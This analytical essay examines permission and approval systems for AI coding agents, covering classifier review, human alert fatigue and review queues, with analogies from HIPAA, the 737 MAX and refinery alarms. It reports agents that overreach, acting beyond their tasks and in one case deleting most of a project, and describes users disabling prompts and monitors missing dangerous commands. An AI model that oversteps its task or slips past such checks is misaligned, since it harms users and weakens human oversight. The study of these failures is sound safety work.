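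For the knowledge test, the researchers described the situation in general terms and asked the model whether the action was risky. Models answered correctly more than 98% of the time. For the identification test, they showed the model the full record of commands and results, and average accuracy fell to 78.2%. For the execution test, they put the model in the agent's position just before the risky step. Models acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases, depending on the model.

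The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything risky would get full marks. The execution test used situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and counted only completely safe behaviour as a pass. The drop between the first two tests is still informative, because they presented the same risks with different amounts of detail. A classifier that reads a long list of commands is in the same position as a model taking the second test.

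The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks. They turned off approval prompts, so the results reflect the agents' own judgement, not a reviewer's. They also avoided AmPermBench's labelling problem by using fixed programs to compare the system before and after each run.

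When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Telling them the task was on a shared or live system, where mistakes spread and can't be undone, barely reduced how often they acted. The study shows that newer agents still tend to guess when they should ask. It doesn't measure whether the agents knew about the danger, so it can't show that the same gap persists.

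### Is an instruction to be cautious enough?

Tang and colleagues tested such an instruction by adding safety guidelines to the agent's prompt. Averaged over eight models, the share of completely safe behaviour rose from 14% to 45%. Giving the agent a separate reviewer, which used the same model and read a general summary of each proposed action, raised the average to 69%. The tests contained only risky situations, so these figures don't show how many harmless actions the reviewer would have stopped.

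In AmPermBench, auto mode became more cautious when a task involved live or shared systems, even though its instructions hadn't changed. It blocked 25% of unsafe actions, compared with 12% in low-risk settings. The share of safe actions it blocked rose more, from 9% to 35%.

Stricter settings can have the same effect in other systems. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's actions with fixed rules, a classifier and, for harder cases, a language model. By default it blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. In its strictest setting it blocked all 280 attacks, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. In 14 of those 18 false alarms, the classifier's confidence was 1.00, so a rule that sent only uncertain cases to a person would not have caught these errors.

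Telling a model to be cautious is therefore not enough to make it fail closed. The instruction makes the model block more often, which prevents some harm, but it doesn't supply missing facts, such as who owns the branch an agent is about to delete. Anthropic's classifier still accepts weak evidence of consent despite its conservative instructions, and rewording them hasn't solved the problem.

The program around the model can fail closed more reliably than the model itself. In the study by Jing and colleagues, ordinary code blocked the operation whenever the model's answer was unreadable, so the block didn't depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. But such code catches only missing or malformed answers. If the model misreads the user's request and returns a well-formed "allow", the action runs.

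## Do people put ambiguous cases in the lower risk class?

Rounding down means putting a case of uncertain severity in the lower risk class. There are good reasons to expect it wherever the person who classifies a case also bears the burden of the review. People approve many agent actions that go beyond what they asked for, but it's much harder to show that they do so to avoid the review. The best-documented cases of rounding down come from fields other than AI.

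### Who pays for the review

Suppose a user has to decide whether deleting old remote branches needs a proper check. Reading the list and asking colleagues would take ten minutes. There is a 2% chance that the deletion destroys work that would take a colleague 50 hours to redo, so the expected loss is one hour of work, and the check is worth making.

But the user may bear very little of that harm. The lost work belongs to somebody else, who may not look for it for months and may never find out how it disappeared. If the user expects to bear a twentieth of the harm, their expected loss from skipping the check is three minutes, so treating the deletion as low-risk saves them seven minutes on average.

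In general, a review is worthwhile when *q* × *H* is greater than *r*, where *q* is the probability of damage, *H* is the size of the damage and *r* is the cost of the review. If the person classifying the action pays for the review but bears only a share *s* of the damage, they benefit from reviewing only when *s* × *q* × *H* is greater than *r*. In the example, the check is worthwhile if the chance of damage is above about 0.3%, but the user personally benefits from it only above about 6.7%. Obviously dangerous actions get reviewed under either rule, so the incentive affects the doubtful actions between the two thresholds.

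Experience reinforces the habit. A user who checks a deletion loses the ten minutes immediately and every time, while 49 out of 50 unchecked deletions do no damage. The user may not hear about the one that does, so the low class will seem to them to have been right every time.

Rounding down differs from inattention, where the user approves a command without reading it and so never judges the risk. It also differs from an honest mistake, such as when a user reads the list of branches carefully but wrongly believes they own all of them. A log would record the same approval in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. Fewer prompts may help an inattentive user, and showing who owns each branch would prevent the honest mistake. Neither gives a user who is rounding down much reason to stop, because the review is still more trouble to them than the loss they expect from skipping it.

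Users' settings fit this account but don't prove it. Many Claude Code users let the agent run anything through an interpreter, which in effect put a very broad set of actions in the lowest risk class. They may have wanted to avoid approval prompts, or they may not have realised how much that setting allowed.

### Choosing "ask" and then approving

Yan ran an experiment in August 2026 on how people supervise an agent's actions. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent sorted out their inbox, got them to the airport and finalized their travel plans. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

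Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 participants approved or refused every action. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5 had already reviewed the actions and escalated ten, including all seven that overreached, and 44 participants decided only those ten. In the third, 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The program then applied their rules and automatically ran any actions outside the four categories, all of which were necessary.

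These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen of the 35 chose "ask" for all four categories. Their rules prompted them about 199 overreaching actions, and they approved 133 (67%). Another 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

Standing rules therefore gave the weakest protection. They blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% when participants approved every action and 54% when the model reviewed actions first. After adjustment, the gap between standing rules and approving every action was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between standing rules and model review was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

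The table shows how often participants approved each overreaching action when they received a prompt for it.

| Overreaching action | Participant approves every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call the airport to confirm the flight** | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| **Add $12 travel insurance** | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| **Permanently delete an old work timesheet** | 35% | 36% | 59% |
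| **Read recent bank transactions** | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| **Post publicly that the user is travelling** | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| **Buy a $25 airport lounge pass** | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| **Read private messages** | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All seven** | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, even though it looks cautious. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked all participants how an agent should handle similar situations. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the prompts for overreach concerned something the participant had earlier said the agent should never do, and participants approved 24 of those 56.

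Participants who approved these calls probably weren't choosing a lower risk class to avoid a review. Approving and refusing each took one click, so approving saved no effort. Participants also had no money or private data at stake. Overreach in this experiment means going beyond the assigned task, which isn't always harmful or unwelcome. Someone might welcome an agent's offer to confirm their flight, which would explain why most people in every group approved that call.

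Choosing "ask" was also reasonable in most categories. For spending, "never" would have blocked the airport ride participants needed, and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. None of the necessary actions involved private information, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked anything they needed. Only ten of the 35 participants did so, while 23 chose "ask", but they had to set the rule without knowing what the agent would do.

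### What explains the higher approval rate?

Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% of participants who approved everything. This doesn't show that setting rules makes people more permissive.

Yan registered the main comparisons before collecting data for them, but not the comparison of approval rates. Yan calls that comparison exploratory because a researcher who examines the data in many ways afterwards is more likely to find a pattern that arose by chance.

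The groups also answered different sets of prompts. The other two groups received prompts for all seven overreaching actions, but participants with standing rules received prompts only for actions their rules marked "ask". Someone who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompt about reading bank transactions. The people most likely to refuse were therefore missing from that part of the comparison, which raised the standing-rules group's approval rate.

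These missing refusals can't account for the whole difference. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions. If every action that didn't produce a prompt counted as a refusal, their approval rate would still be 133 out of 245, or 54%. But the designs differed in several ways, including when people made their decisions and how many prompts they received, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Yan didn't ask participants why they approved particular actions.

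The comparison is also only partly randomised. Yan assigned participants at random at first, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, to bring its size closer to the others. Only 16 of its 35 members came from the randomised stage. Among participants from that stage, standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving everything, so the later recruits didn't create the main result. With so few people, though, the confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

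### Making the classifier justify the lower class

Health-privacy regulators in the United States have dealt with a similar problem, in which organisations classify their own mistakes. If a hospital sends a patient's records to the wrong person, it has to decide whether the error counts as a breach. If so, it must notify the patient, who might otherwise never find out. Notification costs the hospital money and may damage its reputation.

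Under an interim rule, hospitals and other organisations covered by HIPAA had to give notice of an improper disclosure only if their own assessment found a significant risk of harm to the individual. The US health department's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) replaced that test. The organisation must now presume that an improper disclosure is a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that the information has been compromised. It must document its assessment and consider at least four factors: what the information was and whether it could identify someone, who received it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

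HHS said some people might have read the earlier test as setting a much higher threshold for notification than it had intended. It also agreed with critics that "harm to an individual" was too subjective and would lead organisations to different results. Some commenters had complained that the default was unclear. HHS didn't accuse hospitals of deliberately understating harm, so the change is evidence that a regulator saw a risk of under-reporting, but not that hospitals commonly put ambiguous cases in the lower risk class.

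The public comments roughly followed the commenters' incentives. About 60 supported the harm test, including comments from healthcare providers and insurers, who would have to send the notices. About ten, mostly from consumer groups and members of Congress, opposed it. Supporters made a serious argument that organisations know the most about their own incidents and that patients who receive notices about trivial ones will stop paying attention.

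HHS accepted part of that argument and refused to require notification after every improper disclosure. Its example was a fax that reaches the wrong doctor, who calls to say they have destroyed it. The hospital may be able to show that the risk is low, and a notice might only worry the patient. The rule therefore fails closed but lets a case move to the lower class if the evidence supports it, as the De Novo process does for medical devices.

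The available figures don't show whether the presumption changed behaviour. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New HIPAA Reports to Congress Shed Light on OCR Enforcement* (2014), the department received 25,705 reports of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people in 2011 and 21,194 in 2012, both under the old test. McNeil's *Health privacy* (2014) cites a tally showing nearly 46% more breach reports from January to May 2014 than in the same months of 2013. The new rule took full effect between those two periods, but the rise could also mean that there were more breaches.

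The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on self-assessment in a similar way, although it classifies whole AI systems rather than individual actions. The Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 6, a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. Systems that profile people can't be exempted.

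The company that benefits from the exemption also decides whether it applies. The Act as adopted requires the company to document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, and to register the system in a public EU database. The high-risk rules were due to apply to these systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest and dropping the registration requirement for exempted systems. Without registration, regulators could still request a company's reasoning, but they would first have to know that the system existed.

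Many AI systems may be hard to classify. In 2023, before the EU AI Act was final, the appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't clearly place the other 40%. This suggests how many unclear cases companies might be able to put in the lower class, but not how often they do so. The final wording of the Act also differs from the draft.

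### A lower class that assumed a quick response

A low classification can also hide the evidence that would have corrected it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, another analogy from outside AI. Its MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

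Aircraft makers sort possible failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, reports that Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft, but wouldn't prevent them from flying it safely.

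The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would quickly notice the movement, pull back on the controls and readjust the aircraft's trim to relieve the force on the controls. If the movement continued, they would follow an existing emergency procedure. KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, found that the assessment assumed a correct response within three seconds.

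Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by producing the nose-down movement directly rather than simulating a faulty sensor. In the real failures, the false sensor reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shakes the control column. NTSB concluded that none of the three crews who experienced the failure, including one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing told NTSB that its tests had covered MCAS moving the tail surface as far as it could, but KNKT found that the tests had never included movement to the final limit of 2.5 degrees.

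Because the class was "major", Boeing didn't have to carry out two more rigorous analyses that are compulsory only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. One examines what would happen if each component failed, and the other works back from a dangerous outcome to the combinations of faults that could cause it. KNKT concluded that the component-by-component analysis could have revealed that a single faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS. The "major" class also allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor without a second to check it.

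The assumption that pilots would cope therefore justified the lower class, which removed the analyses most likely to challenge that assumption. An agent's operators could repeat this error by rating changes to a live server as medium risk because they assume an engineer would notice a fault and reverse the change. Unless someone has tested that response with the confusing alerts a real fault would produce, the rating is based more on hope that the engineer will catch the fault than on how dangerous the change is.

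The case is weaker evidence about motives. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that financial pressure to compete with Airbus led to extensive efforts to cut costs and stay on schedule. They also found that Boeing hadn't disclosed an internal test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Both findings fit the idea that Boeing favoured the lower class because a higher one would have been expensive. But the NTSB reported that Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models and that they were consistent with official guidance, so Boeing could have reached the wrong class by following the usual method.

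A later decision about the same aircraft shows that choosing the lower class isn't always a mistake. The aircraft would need a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning if regulators classed the false warning as "hazardous", but not if they classed it as "major". The US aviation regulator chose "major" (FAA, 2022), based on simulator tests with its own pilots, Boeing's pilots and airline crews, and on the record of similar failures on the previous 737. An independent board found no objective evidence for the higher class.

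The FAA then tested the proposed remedy of having pilots pull a circuit breaker. In 42 simulated test cases, pilots couldn't reach it with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave their seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the warning but created other hazards that were hard to detect. Trying to silence the warning was more dangerous than the noise itself. The FAA had based the lower class on earlier tests of the false warning itself, while Boeing's tests had left out the warnings that confused the pilots.

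### When people round up

The same incentives can push people towards the higher class. If a company punishes whoever approves a harmful action but holds nobody responsible for delays, an employee who is unsure will refuse the action or pass it on. In the formula above, *s* is then greater than 1, because the blame hurts the employee more than the expected damage would justify, and someone else may have to spend the time on the review.

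Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities and can face heavy fines for missing one, while an unnecessary report costs them comparatively little. Some therefore report transactions that they don't really find suspicious, a practice called defensive filing. The authorities then have to find the important reports among many useless ones. Similarly, if a company made its employees personally liable for every AI agent action they approved, they would probably send reviewers many actions that they didn't really find risky.

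Yan's participants had no such blame to fear, and they still made some errors on the cautious side. Those asked to approve each action refused about 6% of the necessary ones, and "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in the standing-rules group. The participants who decided everything themselves also refused most of the overreaching actions. So people don't always put doubtful cases in the lower risk class. Which class they pick may depend on how the system presents the choice and on who bears the burden of review.

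A researcher could test the incentive itself by giving people the same ambiguous agent actions and varying only who loses time to a review and who bears the loss from a miss. If approvals rose when participants had to do the reviewing and fell when they had to bear the loss, that would be much better evidence of rounding down than approval rates alone. Participants would need to have real money or time at stake, which they didn't in Yan's simulation.

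## What do frequent approval requests do to reviewers?

A cautious classifier sends people more approval requests, and most of the extra ones are harmless. This can make reviewers worse at stopping the dangerous ones in three ways. They pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. They lose trust in an alarm that is usually false. They also tend to miss dangerous items that are rare, even while looking for them. All three are often called "alert fatigue", but they need different remedies. For example, a redesigned prompt may counter habituation, but it won't make the alarm right more often.

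### Habituation to repeated prompts

People can become habituated to repeated prompts without deciding to stop paying attention. The brain compares each new prompt with its memory of earlier ones, and if they seem to match, the person relies on the memory instead of reading. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week, and nights without warnings only partly restored it. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones also heeded fewer permission warnings over time.

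Attention to repeated messages can decline very quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Spending less time is reasonable if the message stays the same, but people may also miss a change. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed people the same dialog box and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change at once.

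An agent's approval prompts are hard to review because the box looks the same each time and only the command inside it changes. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes a shared folder.

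Something similar may happen to people who review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes over seven months. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for human programmers' changes in the same projects fell over a similar period.

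But reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the agents' code got better. Yu and colleagues found that approval was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, which counts somewhat against that explanation. They had no direct measure of code quality, though, so they couldn't separate habituation from justified trust.

### Losing trust in an alarm that is usually false

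Reviewers who distrust an alarm believe it is probably false, and they are often right. Most of a classifier's alarms can be false even when its false-positive rate is low. A reviewer who has checked twenty alarms and found nothing has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, even if it looks different.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a task interrupted by alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are true. When a quarter of the alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them will miss three quarters of the real emergencies, and most of the alarms they answer will be false.

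Hospitals have had this problem for decades with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact badly. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many overrides are good decisions, for instance when the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, so the override rate alone doesn't show how many were inappropriate. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014), prescribers overrode about half of their alerts, and the researchers judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate.

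*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017), a study of 112 primary-care clinicians, found that acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a patient's visit. If those reductions compound, a clinician who gets four extra reminders is about a quarter as likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. A heavy workload by itself had no clear effect, which suggests that uninformative alerts did more harm than tiredness. However, the study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may be sicker, which would give their clinicians better reasons to set some aside.

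### Missing dangers because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment that one of the researchers describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when only 2% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

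Trained professionals seem to have the same difficulty at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a Boston hospital's routine screening over nine months. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Six of the fourteen radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers missed during screening.

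The settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, so they may have read those images differently. But Evans and colleagues couldn't have raised the share of cancer cases to half in a real clinic without the staff noticing.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at distinguishing targets from other items, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, and did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

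Reviewers can also miss a rare kind of danger even when they catch more common ones. In a mobile game about airport security, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a user who has seen an agent propose a few bad deletions may watch for those but overlook a command that weakens a security setting.

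Reading a command differs somewhat from searching an image, so these miss rates don't transfer directly to approval prompts. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. People who approve an agent's commands seldom get such immediate feedback, so the laboratory studies may overstate the effect on them. The effect is still a concern for a fail-closed system, because each harmless case the system adds to the queue makes dangerous cases a smaller share of what the reviewer sees.

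### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested people's attention to approval prompts in an experiment published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no damage, since only the text had changed.

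The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Asking people to approve everything as a backup to the classifier would therefore have interrupted them many times while adding very little protection.

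Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with habituation. But the testers already missed about five in six at the start, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason they failed. They may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in earlier work, expected nothing dangerous, or not understood the commands.

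The decline also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and the design probably made people perform worse than they would at work. The projects weren't the testers' own, so they had nothing to lose by approving a deletion. Their expertise is also unclear, because they are described as professional testers in the article but as developers in the caption of Anthropic's chart. But they may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

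The planted commands probably also made the classifier look better than it is. They were blatant and unrelated to the task, whereas a real overeager action usually grows out of something the user requested. On the vague requests that Ji and colleagues used, the same product's classifier let through 70% of the unsafe actions it reviewed. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment, in which a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%.

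Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as 75 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that people who approve a stream of routine commands will miss most of the obvious dangers that wouldn't affect them personally. It's much weaker evidence about how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

People did far better in Yan's experiment, where those who decided on every action approved only 40% of the overreaching ones. But overreach was common there, sessions of only 18 decisions gave people little time to habituate, and the actions were everyday ones that were probably easier to judge. Each of these conditions would be expected to improve results, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which mattered most.

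### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may well be true, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved about 99% of the requests it received, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

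Suppose a user gets 1,000 approval prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands. A careful user might refuse those ten and another 20 that are harmless but unhelpful, for an approval rate of 97%. A user who refused 30 prompts at random would have the same approval rate but would typically approve at least nine of the ten dangerous commands. Telling the two users apart requires a test that includes known dangerous commands, which is why the 13.6% is more informative than the 97%.

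Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so a general reluctance to refuse the agent doesn't explain why they refuse so few commands. A plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language before the agent does the work, so users may find it easier to judge than a line of code. But users also reject plans because they want a different design, which has little to do with safety. The contrast shows that users engage more with plans, but it doesn't show how many of the commands they approved should have been refused.

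Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison, and the flagging may also skew it. If the company's safety systems flag auto-mode sessions more readily, perhaps because those sessions contain blocked attempts that did no harm, the auto-mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

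### How users get around the prompts

Many users deal with frequent prompts by turning them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of them had in effect allowed every shell command, either directly (5% of active users) or through rules that let interpreters run without asking (another 43%). The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

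A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether, which users can also turn on through an option Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions". At some point, 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure combines very different choices, since "don't ask again" can be sensible for a command that only runs tests.

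Codex users can similarly avoid approval requests by switching to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits, or by writing broad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found one settings file inside OpenAI that always allowed the agent to launch another Codex agent with its protections off. A more cautious classifier might therefore lead to less review, if the extra prompts drive enough people to such settings.

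Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the command. One user turned off the coding agent Cursor's protection against deletions so it could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

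These counts can't show how much riskier it is to turn prompts off. Most of the reports came from GitHub, where people report software faults and would rarely report a prompt that worked. Only 158 of the 290 describe confirmed harm, while the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 of the reports, about twice as many as user review did.

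Programmers' own accounts are more mixed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another read each request and found it exhausting.

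Of the survey respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it only works if reviewers notice that a request is one of these types. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that plainly deserved a closer look. The survey also relied on self-reports from volunteers, and people who approve without reading may not know how often they do it.

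### More alarms than anyone can read

Even an attentive reviewer who trusts every alarm can process only a limited number. For control rooms in refineries and power stations, the guide *Alarm Systems* by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. Up to ten alarms should be manageable in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

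An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed an alarm rate far beyond those limits. Lightning had disturbed the plant that morning. A valve was stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up until a pipe in the flare system broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (1997) found, in *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. The blast injured 26 people, none seriously.

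That is one alarm every two and a half seconds. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that rate, even if every one is genuine. The unnecessary alarms also hid the few that could have helped the operators find the fault.

The limits don't apply directly to coding agents, because a process alarm may take several minutes to diagnose, while a programmer can approve a familiar command in seconds. But agents' requests can bunch together as alarms do. If a shared server fails, twenty agents may all try unfamiliar repairs at once, and a fail-closed classifier will send most of them to the same engineer. A queue then builds up, and the engineer has the least time per request just when a mistake would do the most damage.

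### When more reports carry less information

Whoever sends warnings can also have an incentive to send too many. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) modelled defensive filing by banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In the model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions and decides which to report. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. A report indicates that the bank found a transaction suspicious, but can't fully convey how suspicious.

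With no fine, the bank has little reason to monitor or report anything. A moderate fine makes it look for suspicious transactions and report them. As the fine grows, the bank also starts to report transactions it thinks are probably innocent. In the extreme case it reports everything, and the government learns no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing.

For example, suppose 10 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are money laundering, and investigators have time to examine 50 reports, which they choose at random. If the bank reports its 100 most suspicious transactions and these include eight of the ten, investigators will find four on average. If it reports 5,000 transactions, including all ten, investigators will usually find none of them, even though the bank has missed fewer.

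Takáts found American data consistent with the model. As fines rose, banks filed more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other changes in law enforcement over those years could also have reduced prosecutions. Takáts recommends smaller fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they have a reason not to report transactions they don't suspect.

A team can create the same problem by judging its classifier only by how many risky actions it misses. The easiest way to reduce misses is to escalate more actions, which looks safer as long as nobody measures what the human reviewers catch. Unlike Takáts's banks, a classifier can attach a risk score to each request, which would let reviewers start with the riskiest ones. The score doesn't help if the user sees every request in the same box with the same two buttons.

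## How much delay does a cautious default cause, and where should the threshold sit?

A cautious default causes little delay while reviewers have time to spare, but a lot once they are almost fully occupied. The delay can rise abruptly: a team might tighten its classifier several times with almost no added delay, then add one more rule and have its agents wait an hour for each review decision.

### How waiting time grows

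Suppose one engineer reviews every action that a team's agents escalate, and can clear 20 requests an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the gaps between requests and the length of each review both vary at random. The average time from sending a request to getting an answer is then 1/(20 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the average number of requests per hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of the engineer's time in use | Average time to an answer | Average number of requests in the system |
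|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| **18** | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| **19** | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 |
| **More than 20** | 100% | Grows without end | Grows without end |

Waits build up because the engineer can't save idle minutes for later. When several requests arrive together, the backlog clears only as fast as spare capacity allows. This is ten requests an hour in the top row of the table, but only one an hour when 19 arrive per hour.

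The delay caused by one more false alarm therefore depends on how busy the reviewer already is. Going from 10 requests an hour to 11 adds about 13 minutes of waiting per hour, summed over all the agents. Going from 18 to 19 adds ten hours of waiting per hour, because the extra request, though no harder to review, delays every request queued behind it.

Delays in real queues are often longer than in this model, because agents' requests bunch together and engineers aren't always on call. If ten requests an hour arrive during an eight-hour night with nobody on call, the engineer starts the day with 80 waiting and needs another eight hours to catch up. But the delay matters little if the agent's user has other work to do and nobody needs the result until the next day.

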